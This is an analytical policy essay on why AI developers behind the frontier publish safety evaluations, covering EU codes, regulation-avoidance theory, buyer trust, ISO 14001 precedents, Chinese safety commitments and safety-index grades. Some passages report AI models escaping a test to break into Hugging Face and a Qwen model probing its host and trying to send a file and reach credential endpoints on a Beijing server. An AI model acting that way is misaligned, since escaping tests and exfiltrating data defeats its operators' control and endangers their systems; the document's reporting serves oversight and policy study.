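Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, although *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show by other means that it does. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Meta meant to ignore the law, but good evidence that it wasn't trying very hard to please the regulator. Meta still published more about the safety of Muse Spark in April 2026 than it had about Llama 4, and it is unlikely to have done so to look cooperative in Brussels.

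xAI's choice is easier to square with the legal explanation. The safety chapter is the only one of the three about dangerous capabilities, and xAI was already writing a framework and running tests in that area. It signed where compliance would be fairly cheap and held back on copyright, where compliance might have restricted its training data.

Signing the code is weak evidence that a company publishes much about safety. Mistral signed all three chapters but has published few safety results. Under the code, most of the information goes to the AI Office, so a company can be quite open with its regulator while telling the public almost nothing.

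The EU has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It covers telling people that they are talking to a machine or looking at a generated picture, and does not cover testing for dangerous capabilities. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Meta, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, so Meta doesn't object to every EU code. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, 张颖 (2026) notes that no Chinese model developer signed and that the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company named.

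张颖 suggests that Chinese developers may face conflicting pressures from China and the EU. If they commit to Europe and promote their open weights there, China may move sooner to restrict the export of its best models. If they stay away, the EU will examine them case by case, and they will have no say in how the rules develop. This is a guess about motives, but it would also apply to the general-purpose code, and it might explain why DeepSeek would adopt the EU's terms without signing its document.

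### Publishing to head off a stricter law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, use pollution to explain why companies might restrain themselves before any law makes them. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law. If it does, the companies lobby too, and the government sets a standard between what the two sides want.

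The companies can head off a strict law with weaker voluntary measures because campaigning for the law is expensive. Suppose the law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. The public would be left with 6, so it has no reason to campaign if the voluntary measures are already worth 6 to it. If the law would cost the companies 8, plus 2 for lobbying, and the voluntary measures cost them 5, they save 5 by adopting the measures, and the public is no worse off than after a successful campaign.

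If a campaign would cost the public 12, nobody will start one and the companies needn't do anything. If it would cost only 1, the companies have to offer measures worth 9 to prevent it, which is nearly as much as the law itself is worth. They may then prefer to risk a political fight, partly because voluntary measures raise the final standard if the public campaigns anyway. Companies therefore restrain themselves most reliably when the cost of campaigning is moderate.

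The evidence comes from American factories. In the 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release was largely unregulated at the time. Emissions still fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers compared states, using per-capita membership of two environmental groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. In states where predicted membership was higher, factories released less of the chemicals per dollar of goods shipped.

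They used predicted membership, calculated from factors such as education and voting, because pollution might itself affect how many people join such groups. This deals with that problem, but educated voters might also push factories to clean up in ways unrelated to new laws, such as boycotts or complaints to local managers. Innes and Sam (2008), who also studied voluntary pollution cuts, list several competing motives, including avoiding lawsuits, reducing inspections, and encouraging tough standards that would hurt rivals more. The link between political pressure and cleaner factories is fairly convincing, but it is less certain that fear of new laws explains it.

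Applying this to AI takes some care because the factories' emission cuts were a benefit in themselves, whereas publishing a test result doesn't make a developer's AI system any safer. The model also assumes that companies can't reverse what they have done. A factory with new equipment is more or less committed to it, but a developer can publish a card this year and none the next.

Disclosure may even make regulation more likely. From 1987, a federal law required American factories to report their toxic releases, and the government published the figures two years later. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argue that this made campaigning cheaper and increased the threat of regulation, which encouraged factories to pollute less. An AI developer that voluntarily publishes results showing dangers in its models also makes campaigning cheaper, at its own expense.

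Openness did not keep regulators away from the leading developers in 2026. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Regulators would surely have reacted worse to a cover-up.

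Among followers, Meta's record best fits the idea that developers publish safety evaluations to head off a law. Meta published detailed experiments on Llama 3.1 in July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. Meta opposed that bill, which was stricter than SB 53. The governor vetoed it that September, and Meta published very little about the safety of Llama 4 the following April. But this comparison covers only two releases, and Meta released Llama 4 in a hurry, which could explain just as well why it published so little.

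Followers also have less reason than leaders to publish in the hope of holding off regulation. If voluntary openness persuades legislators to hold back, every developer benefits, including those that published nothing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett show that companies acting separately will do less than companies that coordinate, because each would rather leave the effort to the others. A company will still do its share if the effort would fail without it. That might be true of OpenAI or Google, but legislators in California or Brussels are unlikely to change their minds because Cohere or Naver published a model card. In Seoul, sixteen companies made the same pledges at once, which is a more plausible attempt to hold off regulation than any follower's decision to publish on its own.

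## Customers and investors

A developer that publishes safety results to hold off a law shares the benefit with all its rivals, but it keeps the whole contract if the results win it a customer. Winning customers should therefore be a stronger motive than holding off laws for a single developer behind the frontier, provided that customers care about the results.

### What a buyer can't see

A company choosing an AI model can quickly check its price and speed, but it can't easily find out whether an attacker could make the model leak customer records. The developer probably knows more, but a buyer who can't tell careful developers from careless ones will pay only what an average developer's model is worth. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car.

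Suppose a company could save $500,000 a year by switching from a leading developer to a follower. A serious failure would cost the company $10 million. The yearly chance of one is 2% if the follower is careful and 10% if it is careless. For simplicity, the leader's model never fails. The expected yearly loss from switching is then $200,000 with a careful follower and $1 million with a careless one, so the company should switch only if the follower is careful. Without evidence of the follower's care, the company has to decide based on what it already believes about the follower.

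| Buyer's belief that the follower is careful | Expected loss | Result without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $360,000 | The buyer switches |
| 50% | $600,000 | The follower must cut its price by $100,000 or lose the sale |
| 20% | $840,000 | The follower must cut its price by $340,000 or lose the sale |

A buyer who knows little about a developer may judge it by its country. A follower from a trusted country can sell without any evidence that it is careful, while one from a distrusted country has to prove it or offer a large discount. But a developer's own tests won't reassure a buyer who suspects it of hiding dangers, so a follower facing that distrust should prefer outside testers to a model card of its own.

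In a large company, the team that wants a model usually needs approval from a compliance department, which has to show an auditor or regulator that somebody checked the supplier. If the developer supplies no document, the compliance staff must test the model themselves, make an exception or refuse. This gives the developer a reason to publish something, but when the staff only need a model card for their files, a one-page card works as well as a fifty-page one, and a careless developer can supply one too.

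### Exporters and an environmental standard

The closest precedent is ISO 14001, a voluntary standard launched in 1996 for how a company manages its effects on the environment. A certified company sets targets, documents its procedures and pays outside auditors to inspect them every year. Foreign customers who can't watch a factory themselves can ask for its certificate.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, tested whether trade spreads ISO 14001. Across 108 countries over seven years, they compared how widely companies adopted the standard with each country's dependence on exports and with adoption in its export markets. Trade encouraged adoption if companies in a country's main export markets had adopted the standard, because exporters were responding to customers who valued the certificate.

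A later study bears more directly on distrust. Berliner and Prakash (2013), in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, covered 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. For each country, they averaged the number of certified sites in its export markets, weighting each market by its share of the country's exports. A country that sent 60% of its exports to a market with 1,000 certified sites and 40% to one with 100 would score 640.

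A higher score was associated with more certification only in countries with high corruption, which Berliner and Prakash used as a stand-in for weak enforcement of environmental law. Where corruption was low, customers abroad had no significant effect or a negative one. A plausible reason is that buyers already trusted the law in those countries, so they learned little from a certificate. The result matches the table above in that evidence is worth most to a seller whose country gives buyers reason for doubt.

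Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, reviewed 20 years of studies and found that journals had a substantial bias towards studies that found an effect of exporting on adoption. After they corrected for this bias, exporting still encouraged adoption.

It is less clear whether the certificate wins customers. Song and Sam's conference paper *Does ISO Adoption boost Export Performance?* (2018) found that South Korean industries with more certified companies exported more, especially to rich countries, but found no significant effect on exports to China. Successful exporters may also be more likely to get certified, a problem that Song and Sam reduced but could not rule out. Blyde (2025) studied companies in Ecuador and found that certification made them more likely to start exporting but didn't increase how much they exported. *The Impact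 of ISO 14001 Environmental Standards on Exports* (2021), a working paper on the same question, put the gain at only 0.31 percentage points, or about 4% of the original chance. A certificate seems to help a seller get a first order, after which the customer can judge from experience.

General Motors, Ford and BMW told their foreign suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. AI developers have no certificate for dangerous-capability testing that buyers recognise as widely. If large AI customers made a similar demand, the precedent suggests that developers behind the frontier would meet it, and that Chinese developers among them would have the most to gain.

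### Buying without the document

In 2026 many customers bought or downloaded Chinese models without making any such demand. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). No other country had a larger share, though downloads aren't sales and one user can download a model many times.

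European companies switched mainly to save money and to avoid losing access, according to 张颖. Lindy, which makes AI assistants, cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4, and the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek V3. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline around the world. Washington later lifted the controls, but customers had learned that a foreign government could cut them off overnight. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that runs on a company's own machines. The German engineering group Siemens expanded its work with Alibaba and built Qwen models into its industrial software.

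American companies adopted Chinese models for similar reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and published a joint investigation in November 2026. They found that companies were mainly attracted by the models' low cost, the freedom to adapt them, and performance close to the frontier. The committees wanted to reduce the use of Chinese models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the models' appeal.

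The earlier example shows how a low price can make up for missing evidence. If the follower cuts the company's $1 million bill by 95% instead of half, the company saves $950,000. That is more than the $840,000 loss expected by a buyer who thinks there is only a 20% chance that the follower is careful, so the follower can make the sale without publishing anything.

Open weights further weaken customers' pressure on developers to share test results, because a user can download a model without contacting the developer, and a compliance officer has no sales meeting at which to ask. This may be changing. The House committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and those users can ask for test results as one of its terms.

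### Official fears and bans

Regulators worry that companies don't know which AI models they are using. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that a company may unknowingly rely on Chinese AI through open-source software built on it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also warn that anyone can adapt and rename a downloaded model and put it inside another product. Customers can't check a model card if they don't know which model they are using.

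Some feared dangers would also be hard to rule out with a published test. The programmer Simon Willison points out that open weights don't come with the training data, so a buyer can't be certain that a model will never add a hidden weakness to the code it writes. Even if a developer honestly reported finding no such behaviour, a suspicious customer would still have reason to worry.

The US government has barred DeepSeek from federal agencies' systems, and several states have done the same. ctsd's *Deepseek-Verbot* (2026), a German consultancy's blog post, says that the authorities cited data protection, possible access by the Chinese state and the origin of the training data, but no specific technical flaw. A blog post is a weak source for a government's reasons, but if this one is right, better test results wouldn't get DeepSeek readmitted, because the objection is to who controls the company.

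Private companies may also face limits on using Chinese models. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, reported in July that Washington was unhappy with American companies' growing use of these models. That month the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that the Trump administration would try to make using them legally risky, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Such a threat can deter a cautious company before any rule exists, and publishing a safety evaluation doesn't reduce the threat.

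Publishing safety evaluations helps a developer most when buyers have doubts about its models but are still free to choose them. European agencies may be in that position. In October, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on their own secure systems. Running a model locally stops data from flowing to a Chinese server, but the agencies still have to find out how the model behaves. Published results could save them some work, though the agencies would probably repeat the important tests.

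Gu Zhaoqin, a Chinese lawyer quoted in Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global*, says that compliance is often the first major obstacle for Chinese companies abroad. Gu's examples are national security reviews, rules on moving data across borders and differences between legal systems. Spending on lawyers and local data centres would do more to solve these problems than testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

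### When others publish the results

A developer that publishes nothing leaves others to describe its model to customers. CAISI, the US testing centre, has done this most regularly. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. It then tested GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Each of the four main sections in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has a space for results from the developer, Z.ai. In three of them, CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported none, so customers looking for results in those areas had to rely on CAISI, a US government agency that also chose the tests and the comparison models.

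Those choices can affect how a model looks. CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models with their hosted filters on, since the public gets them that way, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights rather than through Z.ai's own service. It warned that tests of the hosted version might give different results, especially on safeguards. Z.ai could have published such tests itself. CAISI doesn't seem to have slanted its findings against the company, since it also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions.

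Customers can also see government test results before a model's weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. K3 trailed the leading models, but it completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A company's security team could use that result to prepare, whether or not the company wanted to use the model.

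CAISI's work may come to affect sales more directly. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy models. A government test could help decide whether an American developer behind the frontier, such as xAI, wins a contract. But a buyer with its own testers can ask for access to the model instead of a public report, so the agreement gives developers more reason to do well on tests than to publish the results.

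Sellers also publish safety warnings. Microsoft offers other companies' models through its Azure cloud service, and its catalogue entry *Grok 4* (2025) describes the model as "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly. Microsoft found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It advised customers to run their own evaluations before using Grok 4 and to add Microsoft's filtering service.

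The notice shows that a large distributor didn't simply accept xAI's own results, in which Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests. It also shows that a poor safety result needn't end a sale, since Microsoft kept Grok 4 in the catalogue and recommended using a Microsoft product alongside it.

Competitors have the strongest motive to fill the gap. In October 2026 Cohere reported a test in which it asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on, looked for ways to transfer files and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test system had no internet connection.

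Cohere sells AI to businesses and governments that want to keep control of their data, so a story about a rival's model trying to upload a file to Beijing is very good advertising for it. But Cohere also published details that weaken the story. In *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere couldn't tell whether somebody had intended the behaviour or it was left over from training.

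Cohere also ran a follow-up test in which it gave the model the beginning of its own suspicious command and let it continue. In 23% to 36% of these continuations, the model tried to reach an address where cloud servers collect temporary access keys. These rates are much higher because Cohere had already supplied the start of the command. They help explain the behaviour but don't measure how often a customer would see it.

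Even the low rate could matter to a large user. At one in 100,000, there could be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service that handles 10 million agent actions in that time. A developer's short test would probably miss something this rare, so Alibaba could have tested the model in good faith and found nothing. If Alibaba had published its methods, customers could at least have seen what it tested for.

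### Whether publication has won a customer

The best evidence for the market-access explanation would be a customer who chose a model because of its published safety results. Neither the House committees' list of attractions nor 张颖's account of European buyers mentions such results. But companies rarely explain their purchases in public, and a model card may have helped secure approvals that outsiders never hear about.

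Microsoft's catalogue entry for Grok 4 refers customers to xAI's model card for details of the model's tests. Of the available evidence, this comes closest to showing a link between a card and a sale. The card had become part of the sales material within weeks of its publication, so xAI may have published it partly for corporate customers, but this doesn't show that anyone bought Grok 4 because of it.

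Warnings alone may not change what customers buy. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. If an official warning didn't deter those buyers, a missing model card probably won't deter many AI customers either.

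### What investors can ask for

Customers worry about what a model might do in their own business, while investors worry about anything that could reduce the developer's value, including a ban, a lawsuit or a scandal. Large investors can ask to see test results privately before they invest. Publication should therefore matter more to a company that sells shares to the public, because its small shareholders can't make such requests.

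DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a 2026 funding round from leading Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. That year it launched the V4 family without publishing safety results. The investors may have seen private tests, but they evidently didn't insist on public ones. DeepSeek also has the money for safety testing. Astral Codex Ten's estimate for the cost of copying the work of METR and Apollo Research is $25 million, less than 0.2% of what DeepSeek raised.

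Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required each to publish a prospectus warning investors about risks to its business. A company can generally meet this requirement by stating that its models may produce harmful output or that new rules may restrict them, without reporting any model's test results. Such a warning also helps protect the company if shareholders sue, so even a frank one is weak evidence that the company is concerned about the public.

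Z.ai's behaviour after the listing doesn't suggest that shareholders were pressing for safety results. CAISI put the company's market value at $7 billion when it listed and $65 billion by mid-July. In between, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without results on hacking or safeguards, and announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai. If it had believed safety results would attract investors, this would have been a good time to publish them.

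The companies' safety publications don't closely track whether they are publicly listed, either. Zhipu included safety scores in its papers years before it went public. DeepSeek, which relies on private investors, published the most detailed Chinese policy on when to release a model. MiniMax published its account of M4 after its listing, but it also went months after listing without publishing anything similar, though it could have.

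### Danger as a selling point

Like MiniMax's account of M4, Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 could serve as both a warning and an advertisement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The same day, the company announced that its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more.

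KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls cyber defense ability a new selling point. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

Z.ai also published less flattering results. On ExploitBench, the set of browser attacks used in the Kimi K3 assessment, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai's figures are fairly believable, since it reported a score of 24.4% for its older GLM-5.2 on the same test, close to the 24% that UK AISI and CAISI had measured. GLM-5.3's lower score hardly weakened Z.ai's sales pitch, because customers who want to defend their systems mostly need a model that finds flaws.

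The delay is better evidence of concern than the scores, because Z.ai gave something up by delaying. Users who wanted to run the model themselves had to wait two weeks, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used that time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. Z.ai probably gave up little, though, because it could still sell hosted access and nobody else could offer the same model during those two weeks. The delay would be stronger evidence if Z.ai had stated in advance which test result would extend it.

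Z.ai may have hoped to impress investors, but KrASIA reports that its shares closed down 3.6% that day. The fall doesn't show that investors disliked the safety warning, because a stock that has risen about ninefold in six months often moves that much for no clear reason.

The advertisement also reached the House committees, which cited GLM-5.3's hacking ability in their case against Chinese models. They relied on tests by an American developer and by NIST. Z.ai had presented the model as "ready for cyber defense", but the committees warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from its weights for a few thousand dollars.

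## International standing and imitation of the leaders

Besides customers and shareholders, a developer may want to impress foreign officials, scientists and journalists. They buy little from it, but their opinion affects whether governments invite it to summits and believe its account of an accident. Two sociological theories explain how organisations seek this kind of acceptance, and we can check their predictions against what followers have published.

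### Accepted forms and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often set up departments, policies and procedures because society considers them proper, whether or not they improve the work. Having these makes an organisation look prudent, so outsiders are more willing to fund it and less likely to question it. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid looking negligent, even if nobody enforces them. An economic analysis can reassure investors who neither read nor understand it.

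The formal practices that outsiders expect of an organisation often fit its daily work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect "decoupling", in which organisations keep these practices separate from the work itself. Managers keep goals vague and avoid measuring results, as when hospitals try to ignore their cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies often go along with this and accept credentials at face value. Decoupling is most likely where output is hard to judge, and few people can judge the safety of an AI model.

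Meyer and Rowan didn't regard all of this as fraud. Employees who publicly commit to a policy may work harder behind the scenes to live up to it.

If the theory applies to followers, they should publish frameworks and appoint committees more readily than they publish test results, and they should keep outside testers away. Followers outside China do publish frameworks more readily than results on catastrophic misuse. The evidence on outside testers is more mixed, since xAI published LatchBio's tests of Grok 4.6, including its failures, and Meta let Apollo Research examine Muse Spark before launch.

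### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble each other. Coercion comes from the law, or from anyone whose money or approval an organisation needs. Imitation is strongest when managers don't know what works and copy a competitor that seems to know. Professional norms spread through shared training and people who change employers.

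Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a public television station in New York that depended on government money. After the Reagan administration cut that funding, the station had reason to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

Coercion would lead followers to publish documents in a regulator's wording, as xAI did with its framework of June 2026. Professional norms would spread testing practices through the people a company hires. Imitation would lead followers to copy the leaders' choice of documents and tests, especially while nobody is sure what a good safety test looks like. Studies of other industries have supported imitation more consistently than the other two pressures. A follower's results can still be informative if it imitates the leaders, because a copied test can be a good one.

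If developers behind the frontier imitate the leaders, they would be expected to weaken their safety commitments when the leaders do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model neared a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy similarly makes its review of a model lighter once rivals release stronger ones, though DeepSeek may have arrived at this independently.

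### Seoul and Paris

Thirteen of the sixteen companies that signed the safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 were not among the three leading developers. They were Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign, although *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others before the summit.

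Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined around the Paris summit of February 2025. MLex (2025) reported the additions three days before the summit began. Signatories were supposed to have published a safety framework by the start of the summit.

Of the eight developers with frameworks in the earlier comparison, six published their first version, or a draft of it, in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. California's law and the EU's duties for the most capable models were not yet in force, so the timing is good evidence that some followers published to keep a promise made in front of governments. A few may also have been preparing for those laws.

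Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

### The Chinese companies' commitments

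In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seven of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count were among them: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance (through its cloud business). The other two, Moonshot and StepFun, were not among the first signatories.

Singer thinks the drafters worked from the Seoul text, because he finds the wording very close to it and in places identical. He says China often launches a domestic version of an international idea because ideas with Chinese roots last longer in Chinese politics. For instance, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before it signed the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

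| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and throughout a model's life | Test models with simulated attacks before each release or update |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader for safety and set up specialist teams |
| Limits on risk | Define intolerable risk, with examples | Set "realistic" baselines |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Don't develop or deploy it unless safeguards bring the risk back down | No promise |
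| Public information | A safety framework by February 2025, and an account of how outsiders take part | Safety measures and possible risks, with no set document or date |
| Open-weight models | No separate promise | Take "appropriate" measures |
| Independent checker | None named | None named |

The Chinese companies promised more on protecting data and infrastructure, but they didn't name a level of danger at which they would stop. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive while the government was trying to revive the economy and show that it welcomed AI. Almost any baseline would satisfy a promise to set "realistic" ones.

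Chinese regulators also use "safety" more broadly than many foreign readers expect. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions partly written by an organization with a key role in drafting China's AI safety standards. Some check whether a model classifies advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standards. A Chinese company could therefore test each model thoroughly for safety, as it understands the word, without learning whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

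DeepSeek was an early example of a developer that made safety commitments without publishing results. In December 2024 it promised to tell the public about possible risks through documents such as model descriptions, but weeks later it released R1 without safety results. It may still have kept its separate promise to test models before release, since that didn't require publication.

In July 2025 DeepSeek and other signatories published accounts of how they had carried out the commitments. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a revised version released that month, adds promises to cooperate internationally and to guard against the misuse of frontier systems. It still sets no level of risk at which a company would stop. CAICT, the state research institute that led the work, promised to follow up through disclosure and testing. If it publishes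 results for named models, that will provide a check on compliance, which the commitments now lack.

In the Chinese version of the revised text, the companies acknowledge that self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society, whereas in the English version they hope to win the trust of "the international community". CAICT also reported that foreign experts at the launch in Shanghai had praised the companies' voluntary commitments. The commitments were evidently meant partly to win foreign approval, even though the companies' immediate supervisors were in China.

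### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit and called it China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad.

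The British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff. As of June 2025, CnAISDA had no apparent budget or staff of its own, and it didn't test models. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

CnAISDA fits Meyer and Rowan's account. By the Paris summit ten jurisdictions had a safety institute, so a government without one had no obvious representative when the institutes met. But several of CnAISDA's members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do evaluate models, in some cases testing whether a model would advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues also believe that leading figures in the association are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but think the government backed the association mainly to take part in the international discussion.

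CnAISDA may weaken the pressure on companies to publish, because it lets China take part in talks about frontier risk without any Chinese developer having to release test results.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI directly in 2026. After a summit in September, Axios reported that Washington had announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released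 after the talks included this agreement.

China conceded little with its wording, because a 2021 science ministry document had already called for AI to remain "always under human control". Neither government announced that it would require developers to publish safety tests. A private channel for incidents could even replace some publication, because officials could warn each other without telling the public.

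The talks may still have given Chinese companies more reason to look responsible. DeepSeek published its policy, which includes loss of control among its four risk areas, within weeks of the Shenzhen meeting. DeepSeek had probably begun writing the policy earlier, so the talks more likely influenced the publication date than the decision to have a policy.

### How methods and vocabulary cross borders

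Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, pass ideas about testing between China and other countries. Concordia does much of its work in English, and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2025), reviews Chinese rules, research and company practice for foreign readers. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit.

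The two organisations also bring foreign ideas into China. In July 2025 they published the framework that DeepSeek later cited for its red lines, along with test results that, according to AI Frontiers, built on the world's best practices. The framework restored what the seventeen companies had left out of their commitments, so an idea that leading developers and governments had promoted in Seoul reached DeepSeek partly through a Chinese document. DeepSeek probably found that document easier to cite than a British or American one.

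Information also passes through individuals. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and helped build CnAISDA, was one of the seven experts who graded companies for the *AI Safety Index* in 2026. He could explain Chinese practice to the other reviewers, and he knows what they criticise in Chinese companies.

This kind of contact can spread good methods, but vocabulary can spread faster than practice, because a developer can quickly adopt terms like "red line" and "loss of control", while testing for the dangers takes staff and equipment. Singer and colleagues note that the quality of the Chinese institutions' evaluations is sometimes unclear. Reproducible results would be better evidence than shared terms that the methods had spread.

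### What public scoring does

The *AI Safety Index* openly tries to use reputation to put pressure on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and it makes companies' practices easy to compare to encourage them to meet higher standards. Independent experts grade each company from A to F in six areas, and the overall grade is the average.

Five developers behind the frontier appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the July 2026 summer edition. Information sharing is the index area most directly concerned with openness, but it covers things like signing codes and reporting incidents, not the quality of safety tests.

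| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | C | D |
| Z.ai | D | D- | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D+ | D |

Only Meta improved. It had the worst grade for information sharing in December, and four months later it revised its framework and published more about Muse Spark than it had about Llama 4. The low grade may have prompted these changes, as public scoring is meant to do, but California's transparency law also took effect in between, and Meta is large enough for the law's main duties to apply. The company with the lowest grade also has the most room to improve, even without pressure.

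By December 2025, Z.ai had told the institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). In the next edition it received an F in that area, and the reviewers described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". It did answer the institute's survey, which is a small disclosure because the institute publishes the answers in full. Five companies had answered for the winter edition, which *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes as a first. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had always taken part before, did not.

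DeepSeek's case looks like stronger evidence that the index influences developers. In July 2026 the institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade and advised it to publish a full safety framework, and DeepSeek published its policy five months later. But the institute gave the same advice to Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, so the advice alone doesn't explain why DeepSeek acted when it did. DeepSeek also hadn't answered the institute's survey, which it could have done with little effort if it had wanted a better grade.

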